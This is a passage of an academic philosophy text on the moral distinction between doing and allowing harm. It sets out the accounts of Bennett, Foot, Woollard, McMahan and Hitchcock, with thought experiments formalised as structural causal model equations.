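Bennett starts from two stories about a vehicle on a slope above a cliff. In one, Agent pushes the vehicle and it rolls over the edge. In the other, it is already rolling, and Agent could put a rock in its path but doesn't. In each story, Bennett looks for the weakest (least informative) fact about Agent's conduct that, together with all the facts about his surroundings, guarantees the crash.

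In the first story, the weakest such fact is that he pushed the vehicle hard enough to start it moving. In the second, the fact that he smiled is not sufficient. The fact that he turned and walked away is sufficient, but the weakest sufficient fact is that he did not put the rock in the way. Similarly, the fact that the jogger kept jogging would explain the drowning, but so would the less informative fact that he did not pull the man out. Bennett calls an agent positively relevant to an upshot (a consequence of her conduct) if the weakest sufficient fact about her conduct is positive, and negatively relevant if it is negative.

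Bennett then has to say what makes a fact negative, and he can't just look for the word "not". He invents a verb, "to ose", which means not to close. We could say that a crossing gate was open because the keeper osed it, which sounds like something the keeper did. Somebody who grew up with the verb might even explain closing a gate as not osing it. This is the same move as replacing the jogger's variable *R* with *N*.

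Bennett's answer, borrowed from Kant and A. J. Ayer, is that a negative fact rules out very little. If the keeper closed the gate, he behaved in one of a fairly small range of ways, but if he did not close it, he may have been asleep, at lunch or doing almost anything else. "Osing" a gate, which means not closing it, is therefore negative even though the word contains no negation.

### Counting the ways to move

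In short, an agent is positively relevant to a harm when most of the ways she could have behaved would not have led to it. To put this into a structural causal model, let the values of the action variable *X* stand for all the ways the agent could have moved at the time. The modeller sets *X* to each value in turn, keeps the context fixed, and counts how often the victim dies:

*s* = (number of values of *X* that give *D* = 1) ÷ (number of values of *X*)

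The agent is positively relevant to the death if *s* is close to 0 and negatively relevant if *s* is close to 1.

Give the pusher and the jogger ten options each, as before. For the pusher, let *X* = 1 be the push:

*D* := 1 if *X* = 1, and 0 if *X* is anything from 2 to 10

His share is *s* = 1/10. For the jogger, let *X* = 1 be the rescue:

*D* := 0 if *X* = 1, and 1 if *X* is anything from 2 to 10

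His share is *s* = 9/10. Renaming the values changes neither share, and the modeller does not have to mark any value as doing nothing.

The measure also distinguishes the two men when they are at the same pond, although the equation *D* := *P* × *N* did not. If the jogger runs past, the stranger drowns on one of the first man's ten possible movements. Given the push, the stranger drowns on nine of the jogger's ten.

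If the modeller goes back to two values for each variable (push or don't push, rescue or don't rescue), both shares are 1/2. Bennett says that his question has no answer when neither group of movements is much larger than the other. So the usual two-valued model can't be used to classify either case on his account, because it leaves out the individual movements he wants to count.

### What counts as one way of moving

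Bennett needs a rule to stop a modeller from reducing the jogger's share to half by splitting the rescue into nine kinds. His rule is that two descriptions of movement take up equal space if they are equally specific. He gives the example of something drifting north-east at 5 miles an hour and something drifting south-west at 7, with the same margins of error for speed and direction. He admits that the rule wouldn't work for colours, because nobody knows whether "shocking pink" is as specific as "royal blue".

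He uses the rule to argue that rescues take up very little of the space of possible movements. In the jogger's case, we can list a few dozen kinds of movement that would get the man out of the water and pair each with an "echo", a very similar movement at a slightly different angle, so that the jogger looks as if he is trying to reach the man and misses. The echoes are as specific as the rescues, so together they take up as much space. But they are a tiny fraction of the movements after which the man drowns, which also include running on, sitting down and doing a cartwheel. Anyone who divides rescues into nine kinds must divide the failures just as finely, which brings the failures' share back up.

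Woollard, in *Most Ways I could Move*, likes the approach but thinks this way of measuring fails. Moving one's head up and moving it down seem equally specific, yet there may be many more ways to move one's whole body so that the head ends up lower. The same two sets of movements could then be measured as equal under one description and unequal under another. If the descriptions are precise enough to avoid this, infinitely many of them will be needed to cover all the rescues, and pairing off infinite sets does not show that they are the same size, since the numbers between 0 and 1 can be paired off with all the real numbers. Bennett later argued that there are only finitely many possible movements, because a brain has finitely many neurons, each with finitely many relevant states. Woollard answers that pushing a vehicle takes time, and that unless time is discrete, finitely many states can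 follow one another in infinitely many ways.

Her own measure describes a movement by how far each muscle has lengthened or contracted at each moment. The distance between two movements depends on the squared differences between these muscle lengths, added up over time and over all the muscles. A ball of radius *r* is the set of movements within distance *r* of a given movement. One set of movements is larger than another if, for every small enough *r*, it takes more balls of radius *r* to cover. Nobody does this calculation in their head, and Woollard compares us to a dog that catches a ball without being able to calculate where it will land.

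Bennett's account does well on the independence test because it lets a modeller divide up the action variable without relying on her view of whether the agent killed anyone. But muscles may not be the right thing to measure. Woollard mentions an almost paralysed man who can only leave his finger where it is, press it down, or press it down further. Either press calls the nurse. Calling her therefore appears to be an omission, because two of his three options do it. Woollard thinks a more careful account of which movements are "possible" would solve this.

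Bennett himself raises a doubt about counting movements. Suppose his accountant is about to sign over a thousand of his dollars to an African village, and he tells the accountant not to. Stopping the gift takes a fairly specific movement, so he is positively relevant to the village's loss, just as if he had sued the villagers for the money. But cancelling the gift may seem to be just another way of not giving. If we instead count things he could do with a thousand dollars, such as buying bonds, giving it to his children, building a swimming pool or helping the village, the village goes without in three of the four. Bennett finds this way of counting natural but can't see how to turn it into a general method. Without one, a modeller who counted movements in some cases and uses of money in others would be choosing her measure to suit her verdicts.

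### People who keep still

The best-known objection to Bennett concerns immobility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two cases from Quinn. In the first, if Henry stays completely still, dust will settle on a tiny electric circuit and close it, setting off an explosion that kills Bill. Any movement will prevent this. In the second, any movement by Henry will trigger a motion detector and kill Bill, and only complete stillness will save him.

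Suppose Henry has ten options, one of which is to keep still. In the dusty room, Bill dies only if Henry keeps still, whereas in the room with the detector, Bill dies if Henry takes any of the other nine options. On Bennett's account, Henry does harm by sitting still while the dust settles, and allows harm by waving an arm at the detector. Most people would say the opposite, and their moral judgements fit that view. It seems permissible for Henry to sit still in the dusty room if that is the only way to save five other people, but not to move in front of the detector to save five.

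Here "does" and "allows" stand for Bennett's positive and negative relevance:

| Case | Share of movements on which the victim dies | Bennett's verdict | Intuitive verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man pushes the stranger in | 1/10 | Does | Does |
| The jogger runs past | 9/10 | Allows | Allows |
| Henry sits still and the dust settles | 1/10 | Does | Allows |
| Henry waves at the motion detector | 9/10 | Allows | Does |
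| Agent stays on Patient's chest | 1/10 | Does | Does |

Some of Bennett's critics conclude that nobody can do anything by doing nothing. Bennett answers them with the last case in the table, in which Agent seems to kill Patient by sitting still on her chest. The case refutes the critics' claim, but it also shows that no other way of counting options will fix Bennett's account. Agent and Henry each have ten options, of which only keeping still is fatal, so the two models are isomorphic. Anyone who thinks that Agent kills Patient while Henry lets Bill die must appeal to something besides the number of options, perhaps to the fact that Agent's own weight stops Patient's breathing.

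Bennett would rather give up the intuition about Henry. In ordinary life, he points out, keeping still is almost always one of the many options that make no difference. A room where keeping still is nearly the only way to cause an explosion has to be specially built, so people who hear about one assume too quickly that Henry is allowing something. Bennett then changes the story so that Henry finds it almost impossible to keep still, and sweats and strains to do it because he wants the explosion. In this version, keeping still does feel more like doing something.

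But the effort brings in a second distinction, Donagan's. If Henry would have twitched without the effort, suspending his agency would have prevented the explosion, so Donagan's test also counts him as doing harm. Bennett accepts this and theorizes that people use both his distinction and Donagan's, and are comfortable only when the two agree. When they disagree, people fall back on a rule of thumb that moving is doing and resting is allowing.

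This explains the dusty room fairly well. If Henry is slack and comfortable, he would have sat still without exercising his agency, so he allows the explosion by Donagan's test but does it by Bennett's. People then judge by his stillness. But the same theory gives the wrong prediction about Patient. An unconscious man would have suffocated her too, so the two tests disagree again, and Agent is also at rest. The rule of thumb therefore predicts that people will say he lets her die, but they don't.

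When asked what it would take for him to accept defeat, given that hardly anybody shares his view of Henry, Bennett replied that he wasn't trying to describe exactly how people use "make" and "allow". He thinks a clean distinction guides people, though they sometimes drift from it, and that an intuition against his analysis is not a rival analysis. This is a reasonable defence of a theory that gets nearly everything right, but it is less convincing when people drift so consistently, and when their judgements about saving five lives drift in the same direction.

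### Sassan and the time of death

The case of Sassan, the assassin, raises a different problem. Sassan shoots Victor, but his colleague Baxter is ready to do so if Sassan hesitates, so Victor lives only if Sassan turns his gun on Baxter. Since Victor dies on nine of Sassan's ten options, Sassan is only negatively relevant to Victor's death, even though he shot him.

Bennett replied to Howard-Snyder that the relevant upshot is that Victor died at a particular time, or by that time, rather than simply that he died. Baxter would have taken a moment to react, so Victor would have lived slightly longer on nine of the ten options. The share of options on which he dies by then falls to 1/10, so Sassan counts as positively relevant.

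Howard-Snyder rules this out by changing the timing. Suppose Victor is exposed to gunfire for only a fraction of a second, and Baxter stands closer or has a faster gun, so that he can wait to see whether Sassan shoots and still kill Victor at the same instant. The share is 9/10 again. Defining the upshot as Victor's being killed by Sassan doesn't help, because that assumes what Bennett's account was meant to establish. Defining it as Victor's being killed by this particular bullet doesn't help either, because Baxter could have a switch that fires Sassan's gun.

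The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a repair by Woollard, which again tests the agent's behaviour instead of the harm, this time by counting the movements that make the relevant fact about him true. Sassan would have pulled the trigger on only one of his ten options, so Baxter's timing no longer matters. This is an improvement, but the modeller must first choose the relevant fact. Sassan also did not shoot Baxter, which is true on nine of the ten options. Bennett's rule of taking the weakest sufficient fact would select this one, since not shooting Baxter is enough to guarantee that Victor dies. Woollard relies instead on our intuition to pick out the fact that matters, which works for Sassan but brings back some of the judgement that Bennett wanted to remove.

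### A line with no moral weight

Bennett's definition is clear, but it leads him to give up the Doctrine. He thinks it obvious that nobody could be less to blame for a disaster just because most of the other things he might have done would also have led to it, so on his own view the account fails the justification test. Most philosophers who have considered his distinction agree that it doesn't matter morally, though Woollard has argued that it does.

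Bennett argues that killing is then no worse than letting die, other things being equal. He sets aside cases that people describe both ways, such as cutting a climber's rope, and reasons in three steps. First, letting someone die is being negatively relevant to his death under further conditions, such as knowing about the danger or having some responsibility for him, which make the conduct worse if anything. Second, being negatively relevant to a death is no better than being positively relevant to it. Third, being positively relevant is no better than killing. The cases of positive relevance that aren't killings involve another agent or a run of coincidences. Having only hired the murderer is no excuse. If a rock someone kicked caused a fatal landslide only because thunder struck at the same moment, the coincidence doesn't matter in itself, although it may matter that nobody could have predicted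 it.

The argument is valid, but its first step assumes that Bennett has listed everything that distinguishes letting someone die. If there is also a morally important difference in how the death comes about, we won't find it by counting movements. Bennett partly admits this. Three years after the lectures, he wondered whether his distinction was the one people have in mind, but said the doubt could not be pursued until someone proposed a rival. He later added that his distinction's lack of moral significance is obvious only given his way of measuring movements. He had considered giving less weight to movements that are harder to make. The share of movements that lead to the harm would then partly reflect how hard the harm was to avoid, which plainly does matter, but he couldn't make this measure work.

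He also uses difficulty to explain why the line seems important. He compares being banished to Liechtenstein, which confines a person to a very small place, with being banished from it, which leaves him free to go anywhere else. Similarly, the jogger can avoid the drowning only by making one of a few movements, all of which may be burdensome, whereas the pusher can avoid it by doing almost anything else. Suppose that each movement has an even chance of being burdensome, independently of the others. If the jogger has one way to avoid the death, the chance that avoiding it will be burdensome is 1/2. If the pusher has nine ways, the chance that all of them are burdensome is 1 in 512.

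Bennett therefore calls the distinction a signpost. The neighbours' car in their drive is a reason not to play loud music with the windows open, but only because it is a sign that they are at home. Likewise, learning that someone was negatively relevant to a death makes it more likely that he couldn't easily have prevented it, or didn't know that he could. Once we know how hard it would have been to prevent the death and what he knew, the distinction has no further bearing on how we should judge him. If the jogger could have saved the man by flipping a switch on the path, and knew it, Bennett sees no reason to judge him more leniently than the pusher.

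Quinn's two rooms fit this explanation poorly. Henry can sit still or wave an arm with equal ease, and in each room sparing Bill means losing the other five. If people took the number of harmless options as a sign of how easily Henry could have spared Bill, they would judge him more strictly in the dusty room, where nine of his ten options would have done so, but they are stricter in the room with the detector. Bennett can say that people have carried a habit from ordinary life into two very strange rooms. But the habit would then be one of noticing whether Henry moves, not how many alternatives he has, and showing that the number of alternatives has no moral weight would leave open whether something else in the distinction does.

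## Harmful sequences and the removal of barriers in Foot and Woollard

Foot distinguishes doing from allowing by how a harm comes about, and the number of alternatives the agent had plays no part in her account. People ordinarily think of a death as having a particular history, such as the poison or bullet wound that a coroner reports. In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot calls this history the fatal sequence and asks what part the agent played in it. She admits that we can't always pick out a single fatal sequence. In an example that lawyers use, a man sets out across a desert after one enemy has filled his water barrel with brine and another has bored a hole in it. But such puzzles are rare, and she is content to leave some unsolved.

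### Four relations to a sequence

An agent initiates a harmful sequence if she sets it going, and sustains it if she keeps it going when it would otherwise have stopped. She enables it if she removes an obstacle that would have held it back. She forbears to prevent it if it is already under way and she could stop it but doesn't. Foot counts initiating and sustaining as doing harm, and enabling and forbearing to prevent as allowing it.

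| Relation | Example | Foot's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating | Someone puts poison in a man's drink | Doing |
| Sustaining | Someone gives a rolling ball the extra push it needs to crush a man | Doing |
| Enabling | Someone pulls out a plug and the water runs away | Allowing |
| Forbearing to prevent | Someone sees a man about to walk into a trap and doesn't warn him | Allowing |

These relations do not match the difference between action and inaction. Enabling usually requires an action, and Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, uses the actor who fails to turn up to show that someone can do harm without acting. Let *A* be 1 if the actor turns up and *D* be 1 if the performance is spoiled. Then *D* := 1 − *A*. The jogger's case has the same equation, with the rescue in place of turning up. Neither man acted, so a modeller who sorted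 cases by whether the agent acted would have to group them together. Foot thinks the actor spoils the performance. Woollard (2008), in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, suggests that he initiates a very short sequence by staying away.

People might call it killing to turn off a respirator, but Foot finds it morally indistinguishable from allowing the patient to die. She adds that respirators would raise the same moral problems if they had to be switched on again every morning, although a doctor could then end the treatment by doing nothing.

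Foot's account also works well for the case of Sassan, the assassin with a backup. Victor would have died at that moment anyway, but the sequence that killed him ran from Sassan's trigger to Victor's wound. The sequence that would have run from Baxter's trigger never took place.

Critics often summarise the account as saying that an agent allows a harm if the victim was already under threat. That summary needs care. In an example of Kagan's, a king saves his queen from choking and at the same moment stabs her in the thigh. She was already threatened with something worse, yet he plainly does harm. Woollard concludes that the account must be about particular harms, and not about how well off the victim is overall. (The formula of Richens and colleagues would give a harm of 0 here if the modeller treated the rescue and the stabbing as one action and compared it with doing nothing.)

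Quinn objected with the case of a man who has always refuelled his elderly neighbour's furnace before it ran out, without ever promising to. One day the man has to rush off to save five friends, and the neighbour freezes to death. Quinn thinks the man allows this death, although the neighbour was in no danger before the emergency arose. Samuel Rickless replies that the neighbour was in danger all along, from the worsening weather and his own frailty, and that the man had been holding the danger off.

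Woollard agrees with Rickless about the case but thinks Quinn has found a real gap, because Foot does not explain why the man's failure to refuel the furnace isn't part of what threatened his neighbour. Foot could stipulate that failures are never part of a sequence. But she would then be relying on the distinction between action and inaction after all, and would have to say that the actor merely allowed the performance to be spoiled.

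The order of events can't fill the gap either. The mountain rescuer who leaves a man in the path of a boulder allows his death whether the boulder starts to roll before she drives past or several hours later. It seems to matter instead that the sequence is suitably independent of her. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* points out that this can't mean causally independent, because she neither starts nor allows a sequence that would have unfolded in the same way whatever she did. Foot does not explain what else it could mean.

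### Woollard's chain of facts

Woollard's explanation, in her 2015 book *Doing and Allowing Harm*, depends on a distinction between substantial and non-substantial facts, according to Blair (2015) in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*. A substantial fact reports a change or addition to the world, so it can be part of a sequence. Positive facts, about what is the case, are substantial. Negative facts, about what is not the case, are also substantial if they run contrary to what people normally presuppose. All other negative facts are non-substantial and normally count only as conditions in which a sequence unfolds.

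An agent does harm if an unbroken chain of substantial facts runs from her behaviour to the harm. If the harm depends on her behaviour but no such chain connects them, she allows it.

Three versions of Bennett's story about a vehicle on a slope show how the rule works. This time there is a man inside.

- The agent pushes the car, it rolls down the slope and over the cliff, and the man dies. Every fact in the chain is positive, so the agent does harm.
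- The car is already rolling, and the agent doesn't put a rock in its way. The agent did not move the rock, and there was no rock in the car's path. Both facts are negative and neither is surprising, so he allows the harm.
- The car is rolling towards a rock that would stop it, and the agent pushes the rock aside. His push is a positive fact, but it matters only because there was then no rock in the way, which is a non-substantial fact. The chain is broken, so he allows the harm.

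The clause about presuppositions covers the actor's case. Audiences presuppose that actors will turn up, so his absence is a substantial fact, and it leads to another, the show's cancellation. The clause also covers the case of a man in an oxygen mask who switches on a device that sucks all the oxygen out of someone's house. The occupant dies from a lack of oxygen, and that lack is a substantial fact because people presuppose that air contains oxygen.

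Now suppose that the rock belonged to the man in the car, who had put it there in case his car ever rolled. Its absence is no more surprising than before, but Woollard thinks that someone who pushes the rock aside in this case does harm. She calls the absence of a barrier *relatively substantial* if the barrier belongs to the victim, if it belongs to a third party who has legitimately authorised its use to protect him, or if he has a claim to it that doesn't rest on his need.

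*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* gives a reason for this. If the victim's own barrier would have stopped the sequence, it would have stopped without any contribution from the agent. By removing the barrier, she keeps going a sequence that would otherwise have come to a halt, which is what Foot meant by sustaining one. An agent who takes back her own barrier has only stopped contributing. (Woollard's defence of the Doctrine also relies on ownership, since it concerns imposing on what belongs to other people.)

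This account is easy to add to a structural causal model. The modeller labels the actual value of each variable as substantial or non-substantial, then checks whether every value on some path from the agent's behaviour to the harm is substantial. This check is mechanical, so the result depends on how the modeller assigns the labels.

### The net, the payment, the respirator and the gallows

Cases in which someone removes a barrier put more strain on a formal model than the pond cases do, because the agents in them all act. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, made such cases central to the debate. In one of his examples, a man jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter quickly puts a self-standing net below him. While the firefighter is busy elsewhere, the man's enemy takes the net away, and the man hits the ground and dies. Let *T* be 1 if the man faces the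 threat, *B* be 1 if the barrier is in place, *M* be 1 if someone removes it, and *D* be 1 if the man dies:

*B* := 1 − *M*

*D* := *T* × (1 − *B*)

In fact *T* = 1 and *M* = 1, so *B* = 0 and *D* = 1. If we intervene to set *M* to 0, the net stays where it is and *D* = 0.

McMahan also has a version of Bennett's story about an accountant. In McMahan's version, the accountant has misunderstood his client and is about to give 10% of the client's income to a remote village. The money would save the villagers' lives, but the client phones to cancel the payment and they die. Let *T* be 1 if the villagers face starvation, *B* be 1 if the payment goes through, *M* be 1 if the client cancels it, and *D* be 1 if the villagers die. The equations and all the actual values are the same as before. Yet most people would say that the enemy kills the man who jumped and that the client only lets the villagers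 die.

A baseline of inaction distinguishes the pusher from the jogger but not the enemy from the donor. If the enemy had done nothing (*M* = 0), nobody would have died, and the same is true of the donor. Counting movements doesn't distinguish them either, since dragging a net away and cancelling a payment are both fairly specific actions.

One version of the inaction test, which imagines that the agent never existed, gets these cases right. If the enemy had never existed, the net would have stayed in place, but if the donor had never existed, there would have been no income to give away. The test works here because removing the donor also removes his property. For much the same reason, it gave the wrong verdict on the king who let his brother starve.

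The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds two more cases. In the hospital case, a doctor has just plugged a patient into a respirator when five more patients arrive, all of whom will die unless they can use it. He unplugs the first patient to save the five, which looks very much like allowing a death. In the gallows case, an innocent man is standing on a trapdoor with a noose around his neck, and someone pulls the lever, which is clearly a killing. But each agent removes a barrier, either the respirator or the trapdoor, so the same two equations fit these cases too.

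### Four families of answers

The simplest answer is that everyone who removes a barrier does harm, because the harm occurs on account of something they did. Quinn and Bennett both take this view. It fits the cases of the enemy and the gallows, but its defenders have to explain why the donor and the doctor seem only to allow deaths. Quinn says his theory may need special amendments for some cases of withdrawing aid, but he never specifies them.

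The opposite answer is that everyone who removes a barrier allows harm. Readers usually attribute this view to Foot because she classifies enabling as a kind of allowing. Rickless defends the view and thinks the enemy's malice distorts our judgement. He says that a passer-by who moved the net from under one man to catch five others would merely be allowing the one to die.

Rickless treats the gallows differently. In his view, nothing threatened the man before the lever moved, so pulling it initiates a new sequence. This is plausible, but it means that *T* = 1 stands for a threat when a man is falling and not when he is standing on a trapdoor in a noose. The equations do not represent this difference. Adding a variable for the fall through the trapdoor would not help, because that fall depends on the missing trapdoor in the same way that hitting the ground depends on the missing net.

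McMahan and Woollard both think that some removals are doings and others are allowings. McMahan classifies them by asking who provided the barrier, whether it keeps working without further help from that person, and whether it has started to work yet. Let *Y* be 1 if the agent provided the barrier, *S* be 1 if it is self-sustaining, and *O* be 1 if it is already operative. Removing it merely allows harm if *L* = 1, where:

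*L* := *Y* × (1 − *S* × *O*)

The enemy didn't provide the net, so *Y* = 0 and he does harm. The donor was the source of the payment, which had not yet reached anyone, so *Y* = 1, *O* = 0 and the donor allows harm (*L* = 1). The doctor's respirator was already working but needed continued support, so *S* = 0 and the doctor also allows harm (*L* = 1). A firefighter who moves his own net to catch other people also counts as allowing the first man's death, because nobody had landed in it yet. McMahan adds that people can act as a team, so it makes no difference if a second firefighter moves the net.

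The gallows case is a problem for McMahan if the man who pulls the lever also owns the trapdoor. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he is then providing the barrier, and keeping it in place requires the continued use of something that belongs to him. On McMahan's rule he may therefore count as merely allowing the death, even though owning the gallows does not make him any less of a killer.

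| Case | Usual verdict | Quinn and Bennett | Rickless | McMahan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy takes the net | Does | Does | Allows | Does |
| Donor cancels the payment | Allows | Does | Allows | Allows |
| Doctor unplugs the patient | Allows | Does | Allows | Allows |
| Someone opens the trapdoor | Does | Does | Does | Does, unless he owns the trapdoor |

Other philosophers put the removal of barriers in a category of its own. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved. He thinks it is morally equivalent to allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse if the resources the victim needs do not belong to the agent. Timothy Hall calls it denying resources, and holds that it differs conceptually and morally from ordinary doing and allowing. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call it enabling harm. In their view, the agent does something relevant to the harm, but no complete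 causal process connects her action to it. They think she must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it.

A separate category would make classification easier because a modeller could give every removal the same label. But Hanser and Hall still have to appeal to ownership to explain why removing someone else's net is worse than removing one's own.

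*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* gives good evidence that ownership, and not only motive, affects whether an agent does or allows harm. Woollard imagines an agent who needs a net to save his wife, Violet, from another burning building nearby. In one version he takes his own net from under the man who jumped, and in the other the net belongs to that man. His motive, his movements and the two equations are the same in both. Woollard thinks that he permissibly allows harm in the first version and impermissibly does harm in the second. If she is right, adding more physical detail to the equations will not produce the right verdicts, because the two versions differ only in who owns the net.

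In a more awkward variant of her example, the agent takes back his own net only because the heat might damage its expensive frame. Many people would call that murder, though they wouldn't say so of someone who had refused to lend his net in the first place. Woollard explains this by arguing that the distinction between action and inaction matters morally in addition to the one between doing and allowing. She may not need this extra distinction, because saving a net frame wouldn't justify even letting a man die. As with Smith and Jones, condemning an unjustified act harshly doesn't show how much justification it needed.

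### Schaffer's trigger

We can't separate the gallows and the enemy from the other cases by saying that people do harm when a continuous physical process runs from them to the victim, and allow it when there is a gap. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer showed why, with an example that doesn't at first look like removing a barrier.

In many guns, a catch called the sear holds back a spring. Pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way, the spring uncoils, and the gun fires. Suppose a modeller represents a shooting with one variable for pulling the trigger, *P*, and one for the death, *D*:

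*D* := *P*

This is the pusher's equation. Now suppose that she includes the mechanism. Let *C* be 1 if the gun is cocked, *S* be 1 if the sear is in place, and *F* be 1 if the gun fires:

*S* := 1 − *P*

*F* := *C* × (1 − *S*)

*D* := *F*

Apart from the extra step from *F* to *D*, these equations are the same as those for the enemy and the net, with the cocked spring as the threat and the sear as the barrier. Both models are accurate, but a modeller who requires an unbroken process will probably say that the gunman does harm if she uses the short model, and will have to say that he allows it if she uses the long one. If the trigger pushed the bullet out directly, he would again count as doing harm.

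A different gun wouldn't solve the problem, because there is also a gap in the process inside the victim. As Colombo summarises Schaffer's argument, a bullet through the heart kills by cutting off the flow of oxygenated blood that keeps the brain alive. A stabbing kills in the same way. If a gap in the process were enough to turn a doing into an allowing, very few acts would count as killings.

Woollard used Schaffer's cases against two tempting ways of completing Foot's account, one that requires a chain of positive facts and one that requires a transfer of energy. She then proposed her own rule, which differs from the one in her later book. It counts an absence as part of the sequence if the absence results from removing a barrier that was in use to hold the sequence back and was not the agent's own resource. The rule gives the right result when someone takes a safety net from under an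 acrobat. But when a man shoots somebody with his own gun, the barrier is the gun's sear, which is also his, so the rule seems to imply that he, like the man who owns the gallows, merely allows the death.

The rule in Woollard's 2015 book depends on what belongs to the victim, and the victim doesn't own the sear either. A modeller applying the rule could say that the victim has a claim, not based on need, that nobody release the sear while the gun is pointing at him. That seems true, but the claim is hard to distinguish from his right not to be shot. If the modeller accepts the claim only because she already regards shooting as a way of doing harm, the rule fails the independence test in this case.

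### Labels for absences

To distinguish the enemy from the donor, a model must therefore add at least labels for the links that run through an absence and a record of who owns each barrier. The labels look easier to supply, since a gunsmith can find out whether a trigger fires the gun by moving a sear without making any moral judgment. It is harder to decide which absences break the chain.

Interventions help with some of this. Blair describes a landslide that seems to refute Woollard. A man pushes a car with someone inside it down a slope. A large rock stands between the car and a cliff, but the rolling car sets off a landslide that washes the rock away. The chain from the push to the death seems to run through the absence of a rock, yet this is clearly a case of doing harm. Let *P* be 1 if the man pushes, *V* be 1 if the car rolls, *R* be 1 if the rock is in place, and *D* be 1 if the person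 inside dies:

*V* := *P*

*R* := 1 − *V*

*D* := *V* × (1 − *R*)

Woollard suggested to Blair that we imagine that the rock's absence no longer depends on the agent, perhaps because somebody else moved it at the last minute. In the model, this means holding *R* at 0. If we then set *P* to 0, the car stays where it is and *D* = 0. The death still depends on the push, so the push contributes through more than an absence. For the donor, we hold *B* at 0, as if someone else had stopped the payment. Then *D* = 1 whether he phones or not, so he is relevant only through an absence. This test is precise, needs no moral input, and classifies both cases correctly.

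Blair replies with the example of a stabbing. Let *K* be 1 if Smith stabs Jones in the heart, *B* be 1 if blood reaches Jones's brain, and *D* be 1 if Jones dies. Then *B* := 1 − *K* and *D* := 1 − *B*. If we hold *B* at 0, Jones dies whether or not Smith stabs him, so Smith's case gives the same result as the donor's. The gunman's case does too if we hold the sear out of place.

Woollard could say that people presuppose a working blood supply, so its absence is a substantial fact. Blair thinks this makes the verdict depend on how common stabbings are. He raises the same worry about a woman who, fed up with car thieves, removes the brake cable from her own car. A thief steals it, can't stop on a steep hill, and dies. She seems to do harm, and Woollard can explain this because people expect cars to have brakes. But suppose people in her neighbourhood often remove their brake cables, and thieves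 know this and take the risk. The missing cable no longer surprises anyone, so on Woollard's account the woman merely allows the death. Likewise, people in a long war may come to expect bombs that use up the oxygen in the air, but someone who sets one off still kills those who suffocate.

If presuppositions are about what usually happens, a modeller can look them up without making a moral judgement, but some of her verdicts will be wrong. Treating them as claims about how people ought to behave resolves the case of the bomber's victims, but it requires her to use moral standards to label the facts.

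Woollard's clause about ownership offers a better answer to the stabbing case, though not to the brake cable case. If the flow of blood to Jones's brain counts as a barrier against his death, it certainly belongs to Jones. Its absence is then relatively substantial no matter how many people get stabbed.

A structural causal model can answer another of Blair's objections more easily than Woollard did. Woollard holds that some fact in the chain must depend on the agent's behaviour, even if the harm itself does not. Suppose that a man fires his gun at Smith, but Jones had rigged the gun to fire by remote control at exactly the same moment if the man held back. The bullet would have left the barrel anyway. Woollard replied that we can always look more closely and find something that did depend on the man, such as the movement of his finger. Blair answers that Jones could have built a more elaborate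 mechanism. But this case has the same structure as the case of Franz and Hans. Jones's mechanism did not fire the gun, and if we hold that fixed, as Halpern's definition allows, the bullet's leaving the barrel does depend on the man.

### Whose barrier?

The record of ownership is a different kind of input. It passes the independence test, as it did for the lifebuoy beside the pond. In the case of Violet's husband, a receipt would establish ownership.

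Knowing who paid for the equipment is less decisive in a hospital. Colombo shows that Woollard's account can classify a doctor who unplugs a patient from a respirator as either doing or allowing harm. If the doctor counts as part of the hospital, the respirator is in effect his own, and he only stops helping the patient. If it belongs to a third party who installed it to protect patients, unplugging the patient does harm. Everyone may agree about who paid for the machine and still disagree about whether this patient has a claim to it now that five others need it. It is hard to see how a modeller could settle that without also settling whether the doctor may unplug the patient. The same question arises about the firefighter's net, which is why Woollard made everyone in the story about Violet a private citizen.

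Hall also concludes that who has a right to the resource matters a great deal when someone denies it to a person who needs it, but much less in ordinary cases of doing and allowing. The pusher does harm no matter who owns the pond. Hall takes this to suggest that denying resources is a separate category, with rules that come from political arrangements about property, whereas the rule against pushing people into ponds comes from rights they have before any such arrangements. If he is right, recording ownership in a model captures something morally important about the net and respirator cases, but not the difference between the pusher and the jogger.

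Colombo's more general complaint is that accounts based on sequences conceal judgements about what is normal. We readily see a sequence that the neighbour who promised to water the flowers failed to interrupt, but nobody thinks that the Queen of England, who didn't water them either, allowed anything. Colombo thinks the promise makes the difference, so we already rely on our expectations about people's behaviour when we pick out the sequence. She grants that Woollard is unusually open about this, and that the accounts are plausible and intuitive. But she would prefer a model in which those expectations are explicit inputs that other people can see and dispute.

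## Default and deviant values, and what experiments show

In Colombo's preferred model, each variable has one default value, and any other value is deviant. These labels come from work on causation, not ethics. *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock 2007) used them to explain why omissions seem to differ from ordinary causes. Colombo uses them to say who does harm and who allows it.

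### Self-contained networks

In one of Hitchcock's examples, an assassin poisons a man's coffee. The man's bodyguard has an antidote but doesn't give it to him, and he dies. Let *A* be 1 if the assassin poisons the coffee, *B* be 1 if the bodyguard gives the antidote, and *D* be 1 if the man dies:

*D* := *A* × (1 − *B*)

The actual values are *A* = 1, *B* = 0 and *D* = 1, and the death depends on both people's behaviour. Still, the poisoning seems to explain the death by itself, while the bodyguard's inaction explains it only if we already know about the poison. Hitchcock wants to define that difference precisely without deciding whether omissions are causes.

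Hitchcock starts from the idea that some states last unless something disturbs them. A variable's default value is the one we would expect if we knew of nothing that had intervened. People stay alive unless something kills them, so survival is normally the default. For human behaviour, his rule of thumb is that keeping still is the default and voluntary movements are deviant. In the poisoning case, 0 is therefore the default for all three variables.

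One variable is a *parent* of another if it appears on the right of the other's equation. The *causal network* connecting *X* to *Y* contains *X*, *Y* and every variable on a path from *X* to *Y*. Hitchcock calls such a network self-contained if and only if every variable in it that has parents in the network meets this condition:

- The variable takes a default value when all its parents in the network take default values and its parents outside the network keep their actual values.

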